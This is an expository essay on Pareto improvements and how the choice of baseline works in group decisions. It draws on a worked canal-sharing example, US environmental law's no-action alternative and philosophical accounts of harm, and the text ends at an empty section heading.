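# The Pareto baseline in group decisions: the do-nothing option and what counts as an improvement

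## Pareto improvements and the do-nothing option

A Pareto improvement is a change that makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off. It is named after Vilfredo Pareto (1848–1923), an Italian engineer and economist, and is a concept from welfare economics, the branch of economics that evaluates policies and institutions. Economists mostly use it to describe markets, but a group can also use it to make decisions. Its members agree to adopt an option only if it is a Pareto improvement on some reference outcome, and to do nothing if no option qualifies. Which options qualify depends heavily on the reference outcome, because members are judged better or worse off in comparison with it.

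### The terms

A stakeholder is anyone or anything whose evaluation of the outcome counts in the decision. It is usually a person, sometimes a group, and in some applications a moral theory that the decision-maker takes seriously. The options are the courses of action open to the group, and they always include the no-op (short for "no operation"), which means taking no action.

Utility is a number that represents how good an outcome is for a stakeholder, with higher numbers for better outcomes. The economist John Harsanyi (2008), in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, separates ordinal from cardinal utility. With ordinal utility, only the order matters, so 9 is better than 8 but the size of the gap has no meaning. With cardinal utility, the size of the gap also has meaning, usually defined through gambles. Suppose a stakeholder assigns 4, 5 and 9 to three outcomes. On the standard cardinal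 reading, she is indifferent between getting the middle outcome for certain and taking a gamble with a one-in-five chance of the best outcome and a four-in-five chance of the worst. Neither kind of utility lets an outsider compare one person's 9 with another person's 9 without a further assumption.

A Pareto improvement is weak if at least one stakeholder gains and nobody loses, and strict if every stakeholder gains. A move from utilities of (5,5,5) to (5,5,9) is therefore an improvement only in the weak sense, which is what people normally mean by the unqualified term. The labels can mislead because Kenneth Arrow's "Weak Pareto" condition resembles the strict form. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Economics and Economic Justice*, the condition applies only when everyone prefers one option to another, and it is weak because it rarely constrains a group.

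An outcome is Pareto efficient when no feasible alternative is a Pareto improvement on it. Most groups have many efficient outcomes, and some of these are grossly unequal. For example, an arrangement in which one person owns everything is efficient if that person would mind losing any of it.

The baseline is the outcome against which the group measures each stakeholder's gain or loss. The obvious candidate is the result of doing nothing, but a group might instead measure from last year's situation or from what each member has a right to, while keeping inaction as its fallback.

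### The rule as a procedure

With these definitions a group can apply the Pareto rule step by step:

1. List the feasible options, including the no-op.
2. Fix the baseline and write down each stakeholder's utility there.
3. Compare every option with the baseline, one stakeholder at a time.
4. Discard any option that makes someone worse off, and any that makes nobody better off.
5. Choose among the options that remain, which form the acceptable set.
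6. If none remain, take the no-op.

Take three stakeholders who face options A, B and C, with the result of the no-op as their baseline.

| Option | Stakeholder 1 | Stakeholder 2 | Stakeholder 3 | Who loses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No-op | 5 | 5 | 5 | – | 15 |
| A | 9 | 8 | 4 | Stakeholder 3 | 21 |
| B | 4 | 9 | 9 | Stakeholder 1 | 22 |
| C | 8 | 4 | 8 | Stakeholder 2 | 20 |

Each of A, B and C lowers one person's utility by one point, so Step 4 removes all three and the group does nothing. Yet each option has the support of two of the three stakeholders over the no-op, so it would win a majority vote against it. If utilities are comparable between people, the group also forgoes five to seven points of total utility to spare one member a loss of one point.

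All four outcomes in the table are Pareto efficient, at least while lotteries and compensation are unavailable, because every move from one to another hurts somebody. The group has therefore turned down only moves that would help some members and hurt others.

Step 5 can also leave the group with a choice to make. If we add option D, worth (6,6,6), and option E, worth (5,7,9), both pass the test. Stakeholder 1 prefers D and the other two prefer E. The rule doesn't determine which to pick, so the group needs another method for dividing the gains.

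Decision theory has a close counterpart of the rule for a single person. In *Knightian decision theory. Part I*, Truman Bewley (2002) dropped the usual assumption that a decision-maker can rank every pair of options. He added what he called the inertia assumption, that she accepts an alternative only if she prefers it to the status quo. She uses a set of probability distributions instead of just one, and prefers one act to another only when its expected utility is higher under every distribution in the set. If each distribution represents an expert's opinion, as *Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality* (2020) suggests, she behaves like a committee that leaves the status quo only when all the experts agree that the alternative is better.

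Without inertia, according to *Knightian Uncertainty and Expected Utility Theory* (2000), someone with gaps in her ranking can make a series of inconsistent choices. The three stakeholders could do the same. Suppose they already have D, worth (6,6,6), and are willing to make any swap that they do not unanimously oppose. They swap D for A because stakeholders 1 and 2 gain, and later swap A for (5,5,5) because stakeholder 3 gains. Everyone is now one point worse off than at the start, although neither swap hurt everyone. With inertia, the group would leave D only for a Pareto improvement, so it would not make the first swap.

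### Ranking options and testing for improvement

Pareto's idea can also be used to rank options without a baseline. If everyone prefers x to y, then x is better than y. *Welfarist Control Design* (Hall, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial for engineers who automate the sharing of scarce resources, includes this principle among its axioms for any social ranking. It illustrates what can go wrong without the principle using two people and two decisions, one with costs of (1,2) and the other with costs of (3,3). Both people do better under (1,2), but a designer who minimises the Gini index, a common measure of inequality, would pick (3,3) because it is perfectly equal. The ranking principle rules out that choice whatever the two people had before.

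Whether an option is an improvement depends on both the option and the baseline. Option A is not a Pareto improvement on (5,5,5), because stakeholder 3 drops from 5 to 4, but the same option is an improvement on (5,5,3), because stakeholder 3 rises from 3 to 4. Formal models make this dependence explicit by treating the status quo as a separate input. In *Twofold Multiprior Preferences and Failures of Contingent Reasoning* (2020), a choice function takes a menu of options and a status quo and returns either an option from the menu or the status quo, so the same menu can lead to different choices when the status quo differs.

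The Pareto rule also forbids more than the ranking principle does. Someone who accepts the ranking principle must not pick an option when another is available that everyone prefers, but she may still choose A over the no-op and leave stakeholder 3 worse off, which the Pareto rule forbids.

### The contrast with a weighted sum

A maximiser of a weighted sum of utilities accepts the ranking principle and rejects the improvement test. Harsanyi (1955) gave the classic argument for maximising such a sum in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*. He proved that if a social planner and each individual rank uncertain prospects by expected utility, and the planner respects the individuals' unanimous judgements about those prospects, then the planner's utility must be a weighted sum of theirs. Mongin (1994) writes this as u = Σ aᵢuᵢ + b, where u is the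 planner's utility, uᵢ is the utility of individual i, aᵢ is that individual's weight and b is a constant.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, derive the result for two people, Ann and Bob, with very little mathematics. Each person's utility runs from 0 for their worst outcome to 1 for their best. The planner's utility runs from 0, where both get their worst, to 1, where both get their best. Let w be the planner's utility when Ann gets her best and Bob his worst, and v the planner's utility when Bob gets his best and Ann her worst.

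Now give Ann something she values at a, while Bob gets his worst. Bob's situation is fixed, so the planner has to follow Ann's own evaluation, and her value for this outcome is aw. By the same reasoning, giving Bob something he values at s while Ann gets her worst is worth sv. The remaining step compares two coin tosses:

- Heads gives Ann a and Bob s together; tails gives both of them their worst.
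- Heads gives Ann a and Bob his worst; tails gives Bob s and Ann her worst.

Ann has the same chances under either toss, and so does Bob, so the planner must count the tosses as equally good. If x is the planner's value for the outcome in which Ann gets a and Bob gets s, then x/2 = (aw + sv)/2, so x = aw + sv.

The Pareto principle forbids trading any person's losses against another's gains when it is used as a test against a baseline. When it is instead used as an axiom about rankings and combined with expected utility, it commits the planner to making such trades.

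The baseline does not affect the planner's choice. With equal weights she picks B, whose total of 22 is the highest in the table. If she counts gains over the no-op, the totals become 0 for the no-op, 6 for A, 7 for B and 5 for C, which is the same order. For any weights, changing the baseline leaves the ranking unchanged, because subtracting a fixed number from each person's utility lowers every option's weighted sum by the same amount. Harsanyi likewise points out that a utilitarian needs everyone's utility in the same units but does not need comparable zero points.

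Changing the weights would not make her choose the no-op either. Each stakeholder's utility averages 7 across A, B and C, against 5 under the no-op. So if no weight is negative and at least one is positive, at least one of the three options scores above doing nothing. The group that follows the Pareto rule therefore makes a choice that no maximiser with such weights would make.

The maximiser does need the weights, and she cannot get them from the individuals' preferences. Multiplying all of stakeholder 3's utilities by ten changes neither her preferences nor any option's result on the Pareto test. But the unweighted totals become 60 for the no-op, 57 for A, 103 for B and 92 for C, so A falls below doing nothing. One remedy, for which Karni and Weymark (2024) supply axioms, is relative utilitarianism, which rescales each person's utility so that the worst outcome is 0 and the best is 1, then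 adds the results. In the table this selects B again, whatever units stakeholder 3 started with. Hall and colleagues illustrate a drawback with two options that tie under a rescaling of this kind. Changing the costs of a third option changes the ranges used for rescaling and breaks the tie, although neither of the tied options has changed.

Philosophers and economists still argue over what Harsanyi established. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015) recount that Amartya Sen criticised the theorems as hardly relevant to social ethics. Part of the worry is that numbers derived from people's attitudes to gambles may not measure well-being, in which case their sum need not be the one a utilitarian cares about. This objection concerns the moral meaning of the total, not its additive form, so the baseline is still irrelevant.

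### Why people want the rule

The Pareto rule protects each individual because a majority cannot benefit itself by making someone else worse off, however large the benefit or small the loss. The rule also requires very little information. The group needs to know only whether each stakeholder finds an option better than, equal to or worse than the baseline, so ordinal utilities are enough and nobody has to compare one person's gain with another's loss.

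The second attraction mattered greatly to the economists who made Pareto's idea standard. According to the HET Website's *The Paretian System*, Pareto himself held that utility numbers represent only the order of one person's preferences and cannot be added across people. Lionel Robbins (1932) argued that comparing different people's satisfactions requires a value judgement, which lies outside positive science. Harsanyi thought these concerns were exaggerated. Someone with a spare concert ticket may well be wrong about which friend would enjoy it most, but the question still has meaning. If he is right, a group that refuses to make comparisons is discarding information it has, such as the fact that B involves a loss of one point and gains of eight. The case for protecting individuals still holds, since one can accept that comparisons are possible and deny that a group may impose losses on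 a member.

Roy Harrod wrote in 1938 that without comparisons between persons, the economist as adviser is "completely stultified" (quoted on the HET Website). Economists had long recommended free trade and the repeal of Britain's Corn Laws, the tariffs on imported grain. Those measures hurt some producers, so the case for them depended on such comparisons. An adviser who refuses to make them can decline to recommend anything, but a group that follows the Pareto rule still has to live with an outcome. When every other option harms someone, the group takes the no-op and its members bear the consequences.

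## What counts as doing nothing

If a group does nothing, its situation may still change. A canal that nobody repairs can silt up, and other people may react to the group's inaction. The situation at the time of the decision and the result of inaction are therefore different possible baselines, and there are others.

Suppose the three stakeholders are farms that share an irrigation canal and manage it through an association. Options A, B and C are ways of rerouting the canal, worth (9,8,4), (4,9,9) and (8,4,8) to the farms. The no-op is to leave the canal alone.

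### The present and the forecast

The simplest baseline is the present situation. Each farm reports how well off it is today, which gives (5,5,5), and nobody has to predict anything. As before, no option passes against this baseline.

The association still has to decide what it is freezing. Suppose farm 1 switches to a thirstier crop. If the association freezes the water schedule, farm 1 bears any loss from the switch, but if it freezes well-being, the other farms may have to give up water to keep farm 1 at 5. The date matters too, since a farm that had an unusually good harvest last year will want last year as the baseline.

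The forecast is the outcome each stakeholder can expect if the group takes the no-op. To compute it, the association predicts how today's conditions will change if it leaves the canal alone, and what each farm would get as a result. Suppose silt would bring every farm down to 3. Against (3,3,3), A, B and C all pass, because the worst-off farm under each option gets 4.

This baseline requires much more information. The association has to predict the weather, the build-up of silt and the behaviour of its neighbours. It also has to choose how far ahead to look. If every farm declines steadily from 5 to 3 over ten years, each will be at 4 after five years. An association that looks three years ahead would reject all three options, and one that looks seven years ahead would accept them. It is also unclear how long the inaction should last. If the forecast assumes that the association will repair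 the canal next year, waiting looks harmless. AI researchers have to settle similar questions when they measure an agent's side effects against what would have happened if it had stayed inactive.

A group can choose badly if it compares options with the current situation when doing nothing would make things worse. With (5,5,5) as its baseline, the association rejects A, B and C and takes the no-op, which fails the same test because it lowers every farm to 3. Any of the three options would have left every farm between one and six points better off than the no-op did.

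### A world without the decision-maker, and what people are owed

The baseline could also be how the stakeholders would have fared if the decision-maker had never existed. Suppose that without the association, farm 2 would have dug its own channel to the river, and farm 1, at the far end of the valley, would have had very little water. The baseline might then be (2,6,4). Options A and B pass, and C fails because it leaves farm 2 with only 4. The present arrangement also fails, because farm 2 has 5 today, less than its baseline of 6.

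People who want to know whether an institution has been good for them naturally compare their situation with a world in which it never existed. One proposal for powerful AI similarly uses a world without superintelligence as its baseline. The result depends on what would have taken the decision-maker's place. If an association runs a valley's canal, for example, the county might have built a better one without it. The comparison also becomes harder the further back the decision-maker's influence goes. If the association is eighty years old, different families might have farmed the valley without it, and some of today's stakeholders would have no counterpart in that history.

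A baseline of entitlements gives each stakeholder what she has a right to, whether or not she has it now. Suppose that for years farm 3 has taken water that an old contract gives to farm 2. If the contract were enforced, farm 3 would lose one point and farm 2 would gain three, so the baseline is (5,8,4). Only A passes. The no-op fails because it leaves farm 2 three points below the baseline.

To compute this baseline, the association needs a theory of rights and the facts to apply it, such as who signed the contract and whether a later agreement replaced it. Different theories can lead to different baselines. A lawyer might go by the contract, while someone with a moral theory of fair shares might think the contract was unjust from the start. Valid claims can also conflict. If two farms each have a right to the same water, no feasible outcome gives both what they are owed.

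### Baselines computed from the options

The remaining two candidates require no history or forecast. The anti-utopia point combines the worst result available to each stakeholder. Farm 1 does worst under B, farm 2 under C and farm 3 under A, and each then gets 4, so the point is (4,4,4). No single option produces this outcome. A, B and C all pass because each gives every farm at least 4.

If the baseline is each stakeholder's lowest value among the options, no option can fall below it. The test can then reject only an option that is everybody's worst at once, and it protects nobody from a loss. Almost the entire decision depends on how the group chooses within the acceptable set.

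Adding a terrible option to the list can also move the anti-utopia point. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, give the example of a grant-maker who divides his confidence between two versions of utilitarianism, one that counts all sentient animals and one that counts only humans. Three applications are worth (10,10), (20,0) and (15,9) under the two theories, which makes the anti-utopia point (10,0). A fourth application, for migraine research that involves injecting rats with an enormous number of random chemicals, is worth (−50,0). Nobody would fund it, but it lowers the anti-utopia point to (−50,0). Greaves and Cotton-Barratt see this as a reason to compute the point only from Pareto efficient options, which would keep it at (10,0).

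The random dictator point is what each stakeholder can expect if the group draws one member by lot, with equal chances, and lets that member choose. Farm 1 would choose A and farms 2 and 3 would choose B, so A has a probability of one third and B two thirds. The baseline is therefore (5.67, 8.67, 7.33), and none of A, B, C or the no-op passes.

No lottery over the four options passes either. Multiplying farm 1's utility by 6 and each other farm's by 5, then adding the results, gives a score of 114 for A and B, 108 for C and 80 for the no-op. No lottery can therefore average more than 114. The random dictator point also scores 114, and any Pareto improvement on it would have to score more.

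To compute the point, we need each stakeholder's favourite option, everyone's utility for those favourites, and the odds of the draw. Equal odds seem natural for three farms, but someone might prefer to weight them by acreage. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt acknowledge that ties are also a problem. If farm 2 also valued A at 9, it would not care whether it chose A or B, but farm 1's baseline would be either 7.33 or 5.67 depending on that choice.

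Adding an extreme option can move this baseline too, even when the option is Pareto efficient. Suppose the association could give farm 1 all the water, with a result of (10, 0, 0). Farm 1 would choose that if it won the draw, and the random dictator point would become (6, 6, 6). This lowers the baselines of the other two farms, so a coin toss between A and B, worth (6.5, 8.5, 6.5), would now pass, though it did not before.

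The result also depends on what the group treats as a single decision. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe Jenny, who has to choose whether to kill one person or let two die, and also whether to give money to local homeless people or to reducing the risk of human extinction. She is evenly divided between a utilitarian theory, on which the donation matters much more, and a common-sense theory, on which the killing does. If she takes the choices separately, the theories conflict on each, and no option is better on both theories than tossing a coin to decide which theory to follow. If she takes them together, that coin toss, the random dictator point, is worth (0,0). Letting two die and giving to reduce extinction risk is worth (9,9), which is much better on both theories.

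| Baseline | Values for the three farms | Options that pass | Does the no-op reach the baseline? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen present | (5, 5, 5) | None | Yes, unless things get worse |
| Forecast decline | (3, 3, 3) | A, B, C | Yes |
| World without the association | (2, 6, 4) | A, B | No, farm 2 falls short |
| Entitlements | (5, 8, 4) | A | No, farm 2 falls short |
| Anti-utopia point | (4, 4, 4) | A, B, C | Yes |
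| Random dictator point | (5.67, 8.67, 7.33) | None, nor any lottery | No, all three fall short |

For people who are actually negotiating, such as the farms, what would happen without an agreement can help to choose between these. Economists call that outcome the disagreement point. It is harder to identify when the parties are moral theories in one person's head. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest the anti-utopia point (computed from all the options or only the efficient ones), the random dictator point (with each theory's chance of being picked equal to the person's confidence in it), or a point fixed independently of the theories' utilities for the available options. The last might be doing nothing, or doing whatever is best on non-moral grounds. But they point out that the talk of theories bargaining is "only metaphorical", so there is no obvious fact about what would happen without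 an agreement. They would choose whichever point makes the resulting theory of decision-making most satisfactory.

That is a reasonable way to construct a theory, but it affects whether the baseline can justify a veto. A farm can defend its veto on the grounds that the deal would leave it worse off than if the talks had failed. This defense isn't available for a moral theory when the person who holds the theory also picked the disagreement point.

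### The no-action alternative in US environmental law

American officials have had to define inaction in practice. The National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 (NEPA) requires federal agencies to write a detailed statement before taking major actions that would significantly affect the environment, and to consider alternatives, including the "no-action alternative".

The Council on Environmental Quality's *Forty Most Asked Questions Concerning CEQ's National Environmental Policy Act Regulations* (1981) gave "no action" two meanings. When an agency updates a land management plan, no action means continuing the current management. The Council thought that a comparison with no management at all would be "a useless academic exercise". When an agency is considering a project, no action means not going ahead with it.

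Both are forecasts, and the Council wanted agencies to include the predictable reactions of other people. If an agency refuses permission for a railway to a facility, someone may build a road and send more trucks. The environmental harm from the trucks is then part of the no-action alternative. Agencies had to do this analysis even when a court or Congress had ordered them to act, because it provided a benchmark. A baseline can therefore be useful even if the decision-maker isn't free to choose it.

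NEPA requires an agency to consider the effects of its proposal, but the agency may still approve one that leaves the environment worse off than no action would, so the no-action benchmark is not a Pareto rule.

The Council has since withdrawn the 1981 guidance, and its *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026) completed the repeal of all its regulations under the Act. After President Trump revoked the executive order behind the regulations, the Council had concluded that it lacked authority to bind other agencies. Agencies now rely more on their own procedures. According to the Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *DOI Announces Major Rescission of NEPA Regulations*, the Department of the Interior rescinded over 80% of its NEPA regulations in February 2026 and put its policies in a handbook.

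The no-action alternative doesn't depend on those regulations, because Congress wrote it into the statute in 2023. The amended text, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission reproduces, requires agencies to analyse any negative environmental impacts of not carrying out the proposal. A bill in the 119th Congress would create a presumption that taking no action has negative impacts when a federally recognised tribe initiates an action that affects resources the United States holds in trust for it. This would partly replace a forecast with a legal rule about how bad the baseline is.

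In December 2026 Trump signed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, as CBS News reported in *Trump signs sweeping bipartisan permitting reform bill aimed at boosting energy projects*. It amends NEPA again. The lead agency now controls which alternatives to consider, and these must align with the goals of the project's sponsor, according to Foley & Lardner's *Congress Passes BAAJA* (2026). The bill as introduced in September imposed that condition only on alternatives "other than no action", according to the National Law Review's *Senate Permitting Bill Would Reshape Environmental Permitting And Reviews*. Under that version, an agency would compare a project with variants that suit the sponsor and with not building it.

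### Harm, threats and ownership

The choice between the present and the forecast corresponds to a disagreement about harm. On a temporal account, an action harms someone if it leaves her worse off than she was before; on a counterfactual account, if it leaves her worse off than she would have been without it. Suppose the canal is silting up and the association chooses A. Farm 3 falls from 5 to 4, so A harms it on the temporal account. Without A it would have fallen to 3, so A benefits it on the counterfactual account.

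The temporal account has trouble with rescues. A surgeon who amputates a leg to save a patient's life leaves him worse off than he was that morning, but few people would say she has harmed him overall. The account also misses some apparent harms. Someone who hides a sick man's medicine may leave him as ill as before, although he would have recovered with it.

The counterfactual account handles both cases but has other difficulties. Suppose farm 1 drains the canal on Monday, and a neighbour would have drained it on Tuesday if farm 1 hadn't. By Wednesday the other farms are no worse off than if farm 1 had left the canal alone, although farm 1 took their water. *Doing Away with Harm*, by the philosopher Ben Bradley (2012), describes a problem with omissions. Batman buys golf clubs for Robin and then decides to keep them. Robin is worse off than if Batman had handed them over, but Batman doesn't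 seem to have harmed him.

A forecast baseline has these problems too, because the forecast includes what the stakeholders will do. Suppose farm 1 announces that it will block the canal unless the association changes the route. The forecast becomes (5,2,2). A and C now pass, and B fails because only farm 1 would lose from it. Farm 1 has used a threat to make its two favourite options acceptable and to exclude the one it dislikes.

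Robert Nozick (1969), in *Coercion*, distinguishes threats from offers. Roughly, a threat makes the consequences of refusing worse than they would have been in the normal and expected course of events, and an offer makes the consequences of accepting better. But "expected" can mean what people predict or what morality requires. Nozick imagines a slave owner who beats a slave every day and proposes to skip tomorrow's beating if the slave does something for him. This is an offer compared with the predicted course of events, but a threat compared with the morally required one. Nozick suggests that when the two courses differ, the baseline should be whichever one the recipient prefers. The slave would prefer not to be beaten at all, so the proposal is a threat.

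Nozick's suggestion would exclude the blockade from the canal baseline. To apply it, the association would have to know that farm 1 has no right to block the water, so it would need part of the entitlement baseline to make its forecast usable. If the blockade stayed in the baseline, stakeholders could improve their position by announcing that they will behave badly.

Nozick (1974) used a different baseline for ownership in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*. He argued that a person may take an unowned resource if this leaves others no worse off than if they could still use it freely. Someone may not take the only waterhole in a desert and charge what he likes. But a researcher who invents a drug and refuses to sell it does not violate the condition, because the patients would not have had the drug without him. The drug case comes close to using a world without the decision-maker as the baseline.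 Nozick conceded that the choice of baseline needed more work.

G. A. Cohen (1995) objected in *Self-Ownership, Freedom, and Equality* that comparison with free common use ignores other possible arrangements. Suppose two people share some land, and one takes all of it and hires the other at a wage that leaves her no worse off than before. This satisfies the condition, but she might have done much better if she had taken the land herself or if they had owned it jointly. If Cohen is right, a baseline of common use favours whoever acts first.

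### Whether the present deserves its role

The economist James Buchanan gave the best-known defence of starting from the status quo in *The Limits of Liberty* (1975). He argued that any change has to start from where people are, because it would require them to give up claims they already hold. He did not claim that the existing distribution was just. But an outsider who proposes a better starting point has to rely on his own view of what is better, and Buchanan thought that no such view had authority over the people concerned. He counted a change as an improvement only if they agreed to it. Someone who wants to remove another person's advantage should therefore try to win her agreement by offering compensation.

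Buchanan also allowed for peaceful redistribution. If the rich expect that the existing order will collapse and that they will do badly afterwards, they may agree to give something up now. This is sensible, but it means that even on Buchanan's view, where the status quo determines who has to agree, the terms they accept depend partly on a forecast of what would happen without a deal.

Douglas Rae's *The Limits of Consensual Decision* (1975) argued that requiring consensus protects people only from harms the group decides to impose. Their situation can also get worse without any decision, which Rae called utility drift, and the consensus requirement can stop the group from preventing it. The farms that stay at the frozen baseline while the canal silts up are harmed by utility drift.

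Using the forecast as the baseline solves the problem when everyone loses from inaction, but not when someone gains. Suppose the silt diverts water to farm 1, and the forecast is (10,2,2). A, B and C all leave farm 1 below 10, so none of them passes. Farms 2 and 3 would each lose three points compared with today, yet the rule forbids the association to reduce farm 1's windfall. I think this is the most serious form of Rae's objection, because a better forecast would not answer it.

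A similar problem arises in law when a government agency fails to act. *Does NEPA Require an Impact Statement on Inaction?*, an article in the Michigan Law Review, discusses agency inaction that significantly affects the environment. The regulations it examines counted inaction as action only if a court could review it. The article supports that rule as a minimum but warns that environmental harm may go unexamined when courts cannot review the inaction.

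Cass Sunstein's *Lochner's Legacy* (1987) questions whether inaction is ever neutral. In *Lochner v. New York* (1905), the US Supreme Court struck down a limit on bakers' working hours. Many lawyers see the case as judicial overreach, but Sunstein thought the deeper mistake was to treat the existing distribution of property and bargaining power as natural, even though the law of property and contract had helped create it. On that view, a law protecting workers counted as interference and its absence counted as neutrality. When the Court upheld a minimum wage in 1937, it reversed this baseline by describing the lack of a minimum wage as "a subsidy for unconscionable employers".

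Brian Barry's *Political Argument* (1965) illustrates a similar point with a small example. Five people share a railway compartment that has no sign about smoking. If they need unanimity to ban smoking, one smoker can keep it allowed, but if they need unanimity to permit it, one non-smoker can keep it banned. The passengers cannot tell from the compartment itself which rule counts as doing nothing.

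Sunstein's argument undermines the claim that a group stays neutral by leaving things as they are. The association enforces a water schedule every day, and its "inaction" includes that enforcement. But the argument does not refute Buchanan, who never said the status quo was natural. People plan around existing rules, and that gives them some claim to protection even if a legislature wrote the rules last year.

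The starting point also strongly affects where a group can end up. *No-harm principle, rationality, and Pareto optimality in games* (Hargreaves Heap and Ismail, 2022) studies players who pursue their own interests but may not harm others relative to a shared reference point. Its first example is a prisoner's dilemma in which two players get 3 each if both cooperate and 2 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other gets 1.

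The players start at the reference point and take turns. On each turn, a player can stay at the current outcome, change their own action or pass. An outcome takes effect once two players choose to stay at it, and nobody may choose to stay at an outcome that harms someone else. Suppose they start with mutual defection and the row player switches to cooperation, which moves them to (1,4). The column player wants to stay there, but that would leave the row player below her reference payoff of 2. So he cooperates as well, and both stay at (3,3). If they had started at (1,4), any change would have lowered the column player's payoff, so they would have stayed there.

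Hargreaves Heap and Ismail prove that every reference point leads to a Pareto efficient outcome, and that every efficient outcome results from some reference point. They take no position on which reference point is right, and they list disagreement about this among the reasons the principle might not work in practice. Their theorem means that a rule against harm can support extremely unequal outcomes if the starting point is unequal enough.

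In *The Reversal Test* (2006), Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed a way to detect unjustified attachment to the present. Someone who thinks that increasing some quantity would be bad is asked whether decreasing it would be bad too. If she says yes, she should explain why the present level is best. She may have a good explanation, such as the burden of making a change, but if she gives none, we have reason to suspect status quo bias.

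The canal association would struggle with this test if it claimed that (5,5,5) was the best outcome. It refuses to move from (5,5,5) to B, worth (4,9,9), because farm 1 would lose a point. Had it started at B, it would have refused to move to (5,5,5) because farms 2 and 3 would lose four points each. A defender of the Pareto rule can reply that the refusals reflect a view about consent, not about which outcome is better. That answers the charge of bias, but it also means that the association's refusal is not evidence that the present outcome is good.

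Bostrom and Ord's double reversal test adds a temporary disturbance. Suppose a drought would bring every farm down to 3, and a pump would keep them all at 5. The farmers all agree to install the pump. When the drought ends, leaving it on would waterlog some of farm 1's fields and help the other farms, with the same result as B. Switching it off would restore (5,5,5). If the farmers think they should leave it on, Bostrom and Ord would ask why they did not install it before the drought.

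With a forecast baseline, the Pareto rule forbade the pump before the drought, because farm 1 would have lost, but after the drought it forbids switching the pump off, because farms 2 and 3 would lose. This is awkward because the weather, the farms and the available outcomes are the same in both cases. The only difference is that doing nothing now means leaving the pump running.

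## Why no option may pass the test

With (5,5,5) as the baseline, none of the three canal routes passes the test, because each leaves one farm a point worse off. An acceptable set can be empty for several reasons that call for different responses. A large group can improve its chances of finding an acceptable option by thinking of more options, but this doesn't help if two members want opposite things. Sometimes an improvement exists, but the group has no way to find it.

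### The number of stakeholders

Suppose an option has probability p of leaving each stakeholder unharmed, independently of its effects on the others. With n stakeholders, the probability that it harms nobody is pⁿ. The probability of passing is slightly lower, since somebody also has to gain. If the group has m such options, and their effects are independent of one another, the probability that at least one harms nobody is 1 − (1 − pⁿ)ᵐ. The table uses p = 0.9.

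| Stakeholders | Chance that one option harms nobody | Chance that at least one of 100 options harms nobody | Options needed for an even chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35% | Almost 100% | 2 |
| 50 | 0.5% | 40% | 135 |
| 100 | 0.003% | 0.3% | About 26,000 |

The number of options the group needs roughly triples with every ten extra stakeholders, and few groups can come up with that many. Milder options are much more likely to pass. If p is 0.99, a single option has a 37% chance of harming none of 100 people.

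The calculation changes if stakeholders' interests are correlated. If 50 people belong to five blocs of ten, and everyone in a bloc gains or loses together, the calculation is the same as for five people, and an option has a 59% chance of harming nobody. Some options may also be riskier for everyone than others. Suppose half of them harm nobody, and the other half leave each person unharmed with probability 0.8. Each person's average chance of being unharmed is still 0.9, but an option has about a 50% chance of harming none of the 50 people.

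Correlation can also lower the chance that an option passes. Each canal farm is unharmed by two of the three routes, so p is two thirds. If the effects were independent, each route would have a 30% chance of harming nobody, and at least one of the three would do so 65% of the time. But every route harms exactly one farm, so none passes. If ten people consider options that each harm exactly one of them, chosen at random, p is 0.9 and no option can pass, whereas each would have a 35% chance if the effects were independent.

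The options can also be correlated with each other. If a hundred variants of one plan all harm the same person, they hardly improve the group's chance of finding an option that passes the test compared with a single plan. But people usually design their options instead of drawing them at random, and a designer who knows who would lose can try to change the plan to spare them. The formula shows how quickly this gets harder as the group grows.

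### Two opposed stakeholders

Two stakeholders can be enough to leave the acceptable set empty, however many options there are. Suppose that for every available change, one of them strictly prefers the change to the baseline and the other strictly prefers the baseline. The one who gains may differ from change to change, but the other always loses, so no change is a Pareto improvement.

The proof holds whatever happens to the other stakeholders, even if they would all benefit enormously. It also holds if neither of the two likes the baseline. Farm 1 may want more water upstream and farm 2 more water downstream. Both may be unhappy with the present schedule, but between them they will still block every change to it.

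No option can pass if two people, i and j, have opposed preferences about every departure from the baseline, provided neither is ever indifferent. If both are indifferent to an option, it can pass when a third person gains. If the group allows lotteries, i and j must also have opposed preferences about those. Suppose one plan gives i three points and takes one from j, and another does the reverse. Each plan fails, but a coin toss between them gives both an expected gain of one point. No lottery can benefit both if one's gain in utility always equals the other's loss.

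Larger groups are more likely to contain such a pair, because the number of pairs rises much faster than the number of people. A group of 50 contains 1,225 pairs and a group of 100 contains 4,950. If one pair in a thousand is completely opposed, we should expect about one in the smaller group and five in the larger.

People with separate lives can be opposed in this way if they have external preferences, which are preferences about how other people fare or behave. For example, two religious opponents may each want the other's worship stopped.

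### Preferences about relative position

Someone may also care about how much she has compared with others. Markey-Towler (2017), in *Economics Cannot Isolate Itself from Political Theory*, considers the case where person i's utility is xᵢ/x̄, her own consumption divided by the average.

Across n people these utilities add up to n, because total consumption is n times the average. Nobody's utility can rise unless somebody else's falls, so no change is a Pareto improvement and every state is Pareto efficient. Suppose three farms consume 4, 5 and 6, which gives them utilities of 0.8, 1 and 1.2. If farm 1 alone raises its consumption to 7, the average rises from 5 to 6. Farm 2's utility drops to 0.83 and farm 3's to 1, although neither has lost any water or crops. If all three farms double their consumption, no utility changes, so that isn't a Pareto improvement either.

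Markey-Towler concludes that no real economic change is a Pareto improvement. He points out that people compete for jobs and places at elite schools, so one person's gain can reduce another's access to them. But his proof works only if people care about nothing except relative position.

Suppose they care about both, and person i's utility is xᵢ + k(xᵢ − x̄), where k measures how much relative position matters. A change then leaves her no worse off if her own gain is at least k/(1+k) times the average gain. With k = 1, everyone has to receive at least half the average gain. If farm 1 gains 3 and the others nothing, the change fails, but gains of 2, 0.5 and 0.5 pass. So a concern for relative position makes improvements harder to find, but a change can still pass if its benefits are shared widely enough.

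If people care only about their own consumption, the test is very permissive. Markey-Towler shows that a group could then make one person richer without limit, and every step would be a Pareto improvement as long as nobody else lost anything. He expects most people to find this dubious. Counting preferences about relative position would prevent it but could block many other changes.

### An efficient baseline

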